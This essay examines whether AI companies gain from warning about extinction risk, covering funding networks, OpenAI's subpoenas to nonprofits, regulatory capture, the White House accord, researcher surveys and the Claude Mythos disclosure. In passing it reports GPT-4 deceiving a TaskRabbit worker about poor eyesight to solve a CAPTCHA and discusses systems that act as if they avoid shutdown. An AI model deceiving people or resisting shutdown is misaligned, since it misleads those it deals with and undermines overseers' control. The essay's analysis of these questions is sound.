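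*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines how the community that fears extinction from AI grew and developed its epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It traces how ideas from effective altruism spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. The careers advice is the most relevant to the diversion argument, because it is meant to influence which problem talented graduates devote their careers to. But the study describes this community in depth without comparing it with others, so it cannot show what those graduates would have done otherwise.

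Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths as a result. This separation may limit competition between their field and research on present harms, because a researcher at an independent institute does not take a university post that could have gone to a scholar of algorithmic bias.

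### Fellows and advisory seats

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on remote catastrophes and to adopt licensing rules that suit the largest companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the programme promoted particular policies.

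Outside funding for congressional staff is common, and AI companies provide some of it. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A fellow who briefs a senator has real influence, whoever provides the funding. But if the fellowships were meant to produce a law on extinction risk, they failed, because Congress has not passed one.

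The think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, had a more visible effect. According to Politico, it helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that year. The order's reporting rules matched Open Philanthropy's concerns, but the order still covered bias and jobs.

Critics who focus on present harms also held posts in the same government. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, under Lina Khan, hired three people from the AI Now Institute as advisers on AI, including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who now run the institute. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the White House science office while it wrote the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a 2022 document about discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. The commission's advisers were on the public payroll, whereas a private donor paid Horizon's fellows, which matters if the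 objection is to philanthropists placing sympathetic people in government.

Both groups have lost influence in Washington since then. In March 2026 Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and others to his council of advisers on science and technology. Olson reported that the administration has also attacked effective altruism, the movement closest to Coefficient.

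International bodies are more mixed. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 people to a scientific panel on AI, including Yoshua Bengio, who fears AI could cause human extinction, and Maria Ressa, a Filipina journalist known for her work on disinformation. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose reviewers came from 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies. These organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work mainly on present harms, and SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which worry more about catastrophe. The report's contributors included Deborah Raji, who had complained in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately.

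The International AI Safety Report has sections on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, so Roytburg and Miller are unfair to it when they write that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. The critics would have a stronger complaint about who organised it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which concentrated on dangerous capabilities, ran the secretariat with Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute, and a secretariat has more say over a report's contents than a reviewer does.

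### Who pays the critics, and who pays the people who warn?

Critics of the warnings also depend on wealthy donors, some of whom made their fortunes in technology. Gebru started DAIR in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Data & Society, which leads a $3 million Humanity AI project, began with a gift from Microsoft. Humanity AI's funders include the Omidyar Network, which spends money its founder made at eBay, and Mozilla, which gets most of its income from a search deal with Google. Kasirzadeh, who argued for a broader idea of AI safety, had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

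Funding from a technology fortune proves little by itself, but it matters more when the donor stands to gain or lose from what the organisation says. By that standard, there is more reason to question the independence of the Partnership on AI than that of DAIR. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded the partnership, which also includes academics and campaigners. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved. Humanity AI has nevertheless given the partnership $500,000.

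Coefficient has a more direct interest in an AI company, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit may still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of AI safety funding to the stock market listings of AI companies.

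Two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Bass (2026) alleged in a post on X that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funding depends on Anthropic stock. He said the same money paid for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, and therefore for alarmist articles.

Bass's conclusion does not follow even if his figures are right. Anthropic does not pay for grants from a foundation that owns its shares, and it cannot stop them. The incentive is also more complicated than Bass allows. General alarm about AI might make Anthropic look powerful, but a finding that its own models are dangerous could lower its share price. An evaluator that wanted to protect its funder's stock would therefore be tempted to be lenient with Anthropic, which is a reason to examine how independent such evaluators are. Tarbell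 publishes Transformer, whose article on insularity criticised the AI safety field.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees that had worked on California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered it as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit into a business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

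Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits.

Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He said that OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53, and that Encode had no money from Musk. Johnston said he would have answered a simple question about Musk's funding with "man I wish". He said OpenAI instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. Both accounts appear in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

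OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to side with Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, so it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was backing it. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

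Both descriptions of OpenAI's position on the bill can be accurate. The company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. This would have harmonised California's rules with federal and EU ones, and it could also have excused OpenAI from much of the law.

Kwon's suspicion had some basis for at least one target. The Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, had accepted $10 million from Musk in 2015. But OpenAI could have asked about funders without demanding a critic's correspondence about a state bill, and the breadth of its demands is the strongest point in Calvin's favour. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said that speaking up might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get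 the company, but thought it could fight him without frightening small nonprofits.

The courts did not settle who was right. In late August 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it and any role Meta had in the offer (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*), but the ruling did not concern Encode. A jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and by October 2025 Calvin had heard nothing more.

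## Do AI companies gain from warning about their own products?

AI companies may gain from their warnings, but there is little evidence that talk of extinction brings in customers or investors. Critics have a better case that the warnings give companies influence over rules on AI, although most companies have used that influence to weaken the rules.

Critics argue that AI companies gain from these warnings in two ways. The *sales argument* is that a product that could end the world must be powerful, so the warnings make people want to buy it or invest in it. The *capture argument* is that the warnings lead to rules that large companies help to write and small ones cannot meet.

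These arguments lead to different predictions. If warnings attract investors and customers, AI shares should rise after a prominent warning, and companies should use danger in their advertising. If warnings help companies win favourable rules, the companies that warn should ask for regulation, spend money to get it, and end up with rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.

### The sales argument

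Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" to describe critics of technology, though many critics use it for AI companies' own warnings. His 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong" complained about scholars and journalists who accept a company's claims about how completely its product will change the world and turn the promised benefits into horrors. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which Meta tells investors that its technology is very good at making people buy things, and critics repeat the claim when they condemn the technology as mind control.

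By Vinsel's definition, some people who campaign against present harms also engage in criti-hype. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from an education policy centre in Colorado, reports his 2024 complaint that progressive academics denounce the damage technology does and then study the latest fashionable invention, which hardly anyone uses yet. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces a podcast about Vinsel's idea, applied it to sellers as well as critics, describing tales of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

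Most critics used the word this way in 2026. In an April BBC article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", Emily Bender described the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", Tech Policy Lab reported.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gave the example of the *system card*, a document describing a model's training and failures, that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described how GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. It left out the prompts and other help that human testers had given the model. Quanta compared system cards to the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, but noted that AI companies publish the cards voluntarily. It suggested that a frightening story is better advertising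 than any a company could buy.

The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but the example does not show that anyone bought GPT-4 because of the story. Some such disclosures are also no longer voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

The writer Richard Seymour made the case at greatest length, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that criti-hype depends on researchers confusing two senses of "goal". In his account, they may say that a language model has a goal because this helps them predict its behaviour, just as one might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. They then treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

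Seymour's distinction is reasonable, but it matters less than he thinks. A guided missile reaches its target without having an inner life. Similarly, a system that only behaves as if it wanted to avoid shutdown could still be hard to shut down. Even if the warnings are mistaken about goals, that would not prove that they help sell anything.

His explanation of why people build a technology they fear is more useful. He wrote that the risk becomes the justification for building AI, because conscientious people must build it before worse people do. A warning can then help a company even if it impresses no customers, because it gives staff and investors a moral reason to back that company over its rivals. Coxon described much the same reasoning at Anthropic.

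Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an alarmist warning can also be an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. Serazio thinks the industry has spent so much that it needs people to use AI in every part of their lives, which they will do only if it seems extraordinarily good. By this argument, a warning that AI could end civilisation makes it seem that capable, since such a system could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

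His own research suggests the opposite. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. When companies pay for the message and control every word, they apparently choose to make AI look helpful and harmless. Perhaps they leave the warnings to interviews and essays because warnings work better there, but that is a guess.

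Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon claims that executives hide their fear from the press. This also fits the sales argument badly, because someone using fear to sell a product would show that fear to the press. However, the claim is one former employee's impression, and outsiders cannot hear the private conversations.

### Share prices and Anthropic's listing

AI shares fell after the warnings of September 2026, which is rough evidence against the sales argument. Lennard suggested that the same people probably profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety. If so, they could gain from safety spending even while share prices drop, but safety spending involves far less money. Coefficient Giving's forecast of $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares.

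The fall in share prices is little direct evidence of how the warnings affected Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had listed its shares by then. The shares that fell were in other companies, such as chipmakers, that would lose orders if AI development slowed. Investors may have believed the warnings, or only feared that governments would. Either way, the warnings cost shareholders money, at least for a few days.

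Anthropic was preparing to go public throughout this period. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later, the company's market value was about $1.5 trillion.

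The successful listing shows that years of warnings had not frightened investors away, but the warnings did not necessarily attract them either. A profitable company that leads its industry would probably have found buyers anyway. The prospectus also included a warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but US law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and their lawyers have good reason to list too many.

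A critic can still argue that the warnings benefit AI companies over many years by making AI seem important. That could be true, but a few days of share prices cannot confirm or refute it. A better test would be to show buyers at companies two descriptions of the same product, only one with a warning about its dangers, and ask how much they would pay.

### The capture argument

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the small Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, uses airlines to explain *regulatory capture*. This happens when a business that cannot get rid of a law takes control of the officials who enforce it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier. In 1971 the economist George Stigler went further, arguing that industries often seek regulation themselves because it keeps competitors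 out.

Safety rules can favor large companies even if they apply equally to everyone. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits. That would be 0.01% of sales for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of sales for a start-up with sales of $10 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule, particularly if it already pays for such audits.

Critics' best-known example is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI systems above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI had an obvious motive for wanting licensing. Earlier that month, a Google engineer had argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over models that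 anyone could download and modify.

Altman also told the senators that the rules should not burden start-ups or open-source developers with less capable models. This exemption would have protected most small companies at the time, but not one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI. He later abandoned licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous for American leadership if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. If OpenAI had planned to use fear to obtain licensing, it gave up the plan within two years.

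People with opposing politics find the capture argument convincing, but they draw opposite lessons from it. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) described Trump's claim that AI needs no regulation as foolish, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that fear of superintelligence makes the industry more secretive and concentrates it in fewer hands. The capture argument can therefore support either stricter rules written independently of the companies or fewer rules.

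Regulatory capture should also worry people who fear extinction, because a captured agency could certify a dangerous model as safe and so discourage others from examining it. In the LessWrong discussion *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one participant summed up the case for regulation by saying that it often goes wrong, but that a world without it would be even more likely to end badly. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he was generally against arguments of this kind. He thought that supporters of regulation against extinction risk had not thought much about how capture might undermine efforts to reduce it.

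### Karpf's case against Amodei's plan

Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, applied the capture argument to Amodei's first essay on pacing. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and expects the company to revise them if they hinder it. Amodei wants government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so rival companies would have to change more than Anthropic would.

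A slowdown could also preserve Anthropic's lead, because the company was ahead of its rivals when Amodei proposed one. However, rivals might use the time to copy the leader's methods, so it is hard to say who would gain most.

Karpf was most critical of the embedded evaluators and of Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. He replied that banks let supervisors in because the law requires it and because regulators can impose enormous fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no legal right to be there and cannot fine the company.

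Karpf also saw a problem with the evaluators' pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, he thought the money would come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as Anthropic employees doing the same work at the next desk, he thought they would eventually apply to Anthropic for a job. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

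The comparison with Enron is only partly fair. The law required Enron to have an auditor, and that requirement didn't prevent the disaster. Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, directly, for profitable consulting work as well as audits. But Karpf is right that access by invitation is weaker than access by law. Amodei's second essay, which appeared ten weeks after Karpf wrote, partly answers him by proposing that the law require evaluators and let government block dangerous models.

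Karpf also questioned whether the industry needs to design new rules. He cited Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to run, could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products do. This is a good answer to the danger of capture, because AI companies did not write the general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and an agency that supervises thousands of businesses depends less on any one industry.

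Under Khan, the commission brought several such cases against companies that used or sold AI deceptively, including DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. But enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews. Liability also works mainly after someone has suffered harm, which makes it a poor remedy for extinction, though the prospect of paying for smaller disasters may make a company more careful.

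The journalist Sirota (2026) agreed that liability laws have limited the risks of technology before. He thought the main obstacle was corruption, because technology companies could buy enough political power to block the necessary laws.

### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement to follow the September warnings left the companies largely in charge of their own safety. President Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which by then included xAI.

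Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described the accord's commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted that the accord creates no legal duties for now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted four layers of oversight and reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

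In early December Reuters reported the first deadlines. The companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The accord fits one half of the capture argument. The companies are choosing the auditors who will check them, which makes those auditors more like Arthur Andersen at Enron than Amodei's evaluators are. But a voluntary agreement does not keep out small competitors, because they can ignore it. That could change if the White House makes the accord binding, because six of the richest companies in the world would then have helped shape rules that every smaller developer has to follow.

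It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed. Trump had said two weeks earlier that the feared events would not happen. He may have wanted to calm the public, or to keep Congress from passing something stricter. The companies got light supervision from a president who rejected their warnings, which is not the result one would expect from a campaign to frighten the government into licensing.

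### Lobbying and election money

Most AI companies did not support the main bills on catastrophic risk, though we would expect them to if they wanted their warnings to bring about regulation. The table compares three companies' positions on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, with the money that the companies or their leaders had committed to elections by February 2026.

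| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Election money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | None from the company, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws |
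| Meta | Opposed it | About $65 million for its own political funds, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First Action is not connected to the polling company Public First.

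The capture argument predicts that AI companies that warn of danger will support regulation and that those that don't will oppose it. Meta and Anthropic fit this pattern. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and the company has spent heavily against regulation. Anthropic has warned most and has supported more rules than its rivals. OpenAI fits less well, because its leaders warned of extinction and proposed licensing, but the company then opposed SB 1047, the best-known bill on the subject. Musk is a difficult case for a different reason, because he supported the bill while running an AI company that it would have covered.

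Some critics would reasonably call opposing rules capture too, because a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws also serves the industry. But if supporting a bill and opposing it both count as evidence of capture, no lobbying record could count against the argument. Critics need to specify which companies want which rules, as Karpf did.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to use the law against start-ups would have preferred it without the revenue threshold.

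### The models Anthropic had to withdraw

The government's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a successful plan by the company to capture it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare reported in October.

The reasons are disputed. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an Atlantic article about a test of the model Fable. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic was not paying her, the testers gave Fable deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and some manual steps followed. Moussouris thought this was how a tool for defending computers should behave. Willison also quoted an Axios report that blamed personality clashes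 between Anthropic and the administration, though much of that report relied on unnamed people close to one side or the other.

Neither explanation shows that Anthropic's warnings caused the order, but the warnings may have made it easier to defend. A company that says powerful models are dangerous is in a weak position to object when officials treat one as dangerous, so by warning about its own products it risks having them banned.

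The affair did lead to something like the licensing that Altman had once proposed. OpenAI initially limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and Lawfare described a licensing system that exists in practice without a law establishing it. Companies on good terms with officials could benefit from such a system, though Anthropic was evidently not on good terms with them in June.

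### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the most direct defence of the people who warn. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: hype, distraction from nearer harms, and regulatory capture. Alexander called all of these stories "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has a side in the dispute, since in 2025 he helped Daniel Kokotajlo write a widely read forecast of AI catastrophe.

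#### Are independent experts just as worried?

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. He reported that over half saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. He described the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that they had published at leading AI conferences or journals, but company researchers publish there too, so the survey did not select respondents for independence.

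AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method as used in the very similar 2023 survey. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% replied. People who already feared AI were probably keener to answer, but this can't explain the result, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median estimate as the whole group, 5%. The median was also at least 5% among researchers in industry and among those in academia.

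The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The survey divided people at random among three versions:

- Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.
- The same happens within the next 100 years.
- Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it.

In 2023 the median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the version about control. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so respondents had apparently not thought about the number very precisely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the version. Alexander's "over half" would have been true of only one version in 2023, and he did not say which version his 2024 figure came from.

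The average can also mislead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 2023 mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, for the version about AI advances in general. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

Some participants in the survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace disliked its questions. The computer scientist Tim van Erven told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part in an earlier round because the survey never said how AI would cause extinction. He feared that people were using such vague ideas to distract from more urgent problems. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the danger real.

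A survey by University College London seems to contradict Alexander. The university asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs came up more often. AI Impacts considers that survey weaker than its own, partly because only 4% of those invited took part.

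The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London survey supports part of Alexander's case, because the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. If company researchers had a financial reason to exaggerate the danger, they should have mentioned extinction more often than university researchers did. But the same figure makes "just as concerned" less impressive, since few people in either group put extinction first.

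Both surveys predate the events of 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A company that sells frontier AI would be unlikely to use that finding to advertise its products.

Alexander also named individual experts, and some of his examples are stronger than others. Bengio is an academic who heads a research institute. Alexander was wrong to write that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google for about ten years. He left in 2023 and has spoken most freely since then. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, runs an AI company and is not worried. Executives like him can have a financial reason to play down the danger.

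Paul Christiano is the weakest example. Alexander described him as having left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, but by the time the essay appeared in October he had been on OpenAI's board for five weeks and was no longer an outsider. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted his fear of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano had held such views for years, so he probably did not adopt them to get a board seat.

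Resignations are better evidence that the warnings are sincere, because the people who quit gave something up. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he thought refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the demand.

#### What the leaders said before they had companies

Amodei's record is the best support for Alexander's second reason. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The transcript is 62 pages long.

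In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped to get organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO, to prevent an arms race. According to Hedley's account in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

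Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development is much older than Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2014.

This evidence nearly rules out the idea that the leaders invented their fears to sell products. It is weaker evidence on whether the fears were useful to them. Seymour points out that fear of what Google's DeepMind might do was one reason for founding OpenAI. That fear helped the founders attract money and talented staff before there was any product to sell.

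#### Would the plot be foolish?

Events give some support to Alexander's third reason. AI was already unpopular, and people who fear a product do not usually think better of the company that makes it. The warnings of 2026 led to falling share prices, a ten-hour hearing in New York, protests outside Anthropic's offices and demands for a ban on the companies' most valuable research.

But companies could still be using warnings to promote themselves, even if the plan is foolish. Warnings also did companies much less harm in 2023, when an executive who gave one was more likely to get an invitation to meet a prime minister than a subpoena. And warnings that hurt the industry as a whole may help one company in it. Anthropic, for example, could lose customers to general alarm about AI but replace them with customers from OpenAI by seeming more responsible.

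### Sincere people can still benefit

Alexander's first two reasons answer a charge of insincerity that several of the best critics do not make. Karpf and Seymour accept that people at Anthropic believe what they say, and Serazio thinks it matters little whether the sales pitch is intentional. They argue that a sincere warning can still bring its author money or power, and that people tend to prefer solutions that suit them.

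In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how regulation often wins support from "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists sincerely wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported the ban because they profited from selling alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in 2023, with the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. He had his own interest, since his firm invests in companies that would have to obey AI regulation.

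The two groups in Yandle's story are different people, but the head of an AI company can belong to both, which makes motives nearly impossible to separate. Amodei may want outside evaluators because he fears catastrophe, because Anthropic already has them, or for both reasons, and he might not be able to tell which matters more.

Selection by investors may have a larger effect than anyone's private motives. Amodei and Yudkowsky discussed the same danger in 2013. Amodei came to believe that careful people should build the technology, and he now runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky, who decided that everyone should stop, works at a small non-profit. Investors had no reason to give billions to someone who didn't want to build it. The people who now lead AI companies may all be sincere, but they hold those positions partly because their beliefs were compatible with raising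 money.

The same pressure continues after a company has grown. Investors and the suppliers of computing power expect a return, and an executive whose fears led to a long pause might lose the job. This could explain why companies that talk about extinction so often propose measures that would not threaten their business.

That reason alone does not justify rejecting a proposal. A careful bank benefits when regulators inspect careless ones, and so do its customers. It is more useful to ask how much a proposal would require of the company beyond what it already does. By that standard, embedded evaluators would require little of Anthropic, because it had already promised to accept them. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would require considerably more, since its voluntary wait is only 14 days. Amodei also thinks a federal law should not shield companies from liability, and that liability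 could burden Anthropic even more.

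## Can outsiders check what companies say about the danger of their systems?

Outsiders can check many claims about what an AI system can do, and they have confirmed the most alarming recent ones, which concern hacking. They find it harder to check what a system did in a particular test or incident, because the company usually holds the records. Nobody has a test that could confirm or refute an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction.

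People on both sides of the dispute often treat these claims as one. Some take a model's skill at hacking as evidence that AI will kill everyone, and some who doubt that AI will kill everyone also doubt that the model is good at hacking. But a hospital could lose its records to an AI-assisted attack even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Amodei was then the company's research director. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions while it and several universities looked for misuse. In August two Brown University graduates built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen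 no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI was right that the model could write convincing paragraphs, but wrong, or at least early, about the harm. It had also said from the start that it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision, so it was more cautious than people now describe it. There was little left to argue about once anyone could download GPT-2 and see what it wrote.

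### Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave the public no such opportunity when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. It also said Mythos had found thousands of serious *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

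Security specialists complained that nobody could check Anthropic's claim that its model had found thousands of zero-days. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the seven pages on cybersecurity in the model's 244-page system card contain no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. The "thousands" figure appeared only in a launch blog post and the Glasswing announcement. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also objected to the missing false-positive rate.

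The error rate matters because software that searches for flaws often reports harmless things. If nine out of ten reports are wrong, 5,000 reports contain only 500 flaws, and somebody has to read all 5,000 to find them. Anthropic had experts review 198 of Mythos's reports by hand, and they mostly agreed with its ratings of how serious each flaw was, but thousands of other reports had not been reviewed. The company had a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still exploit, but publishing an error rate would not have helped them.

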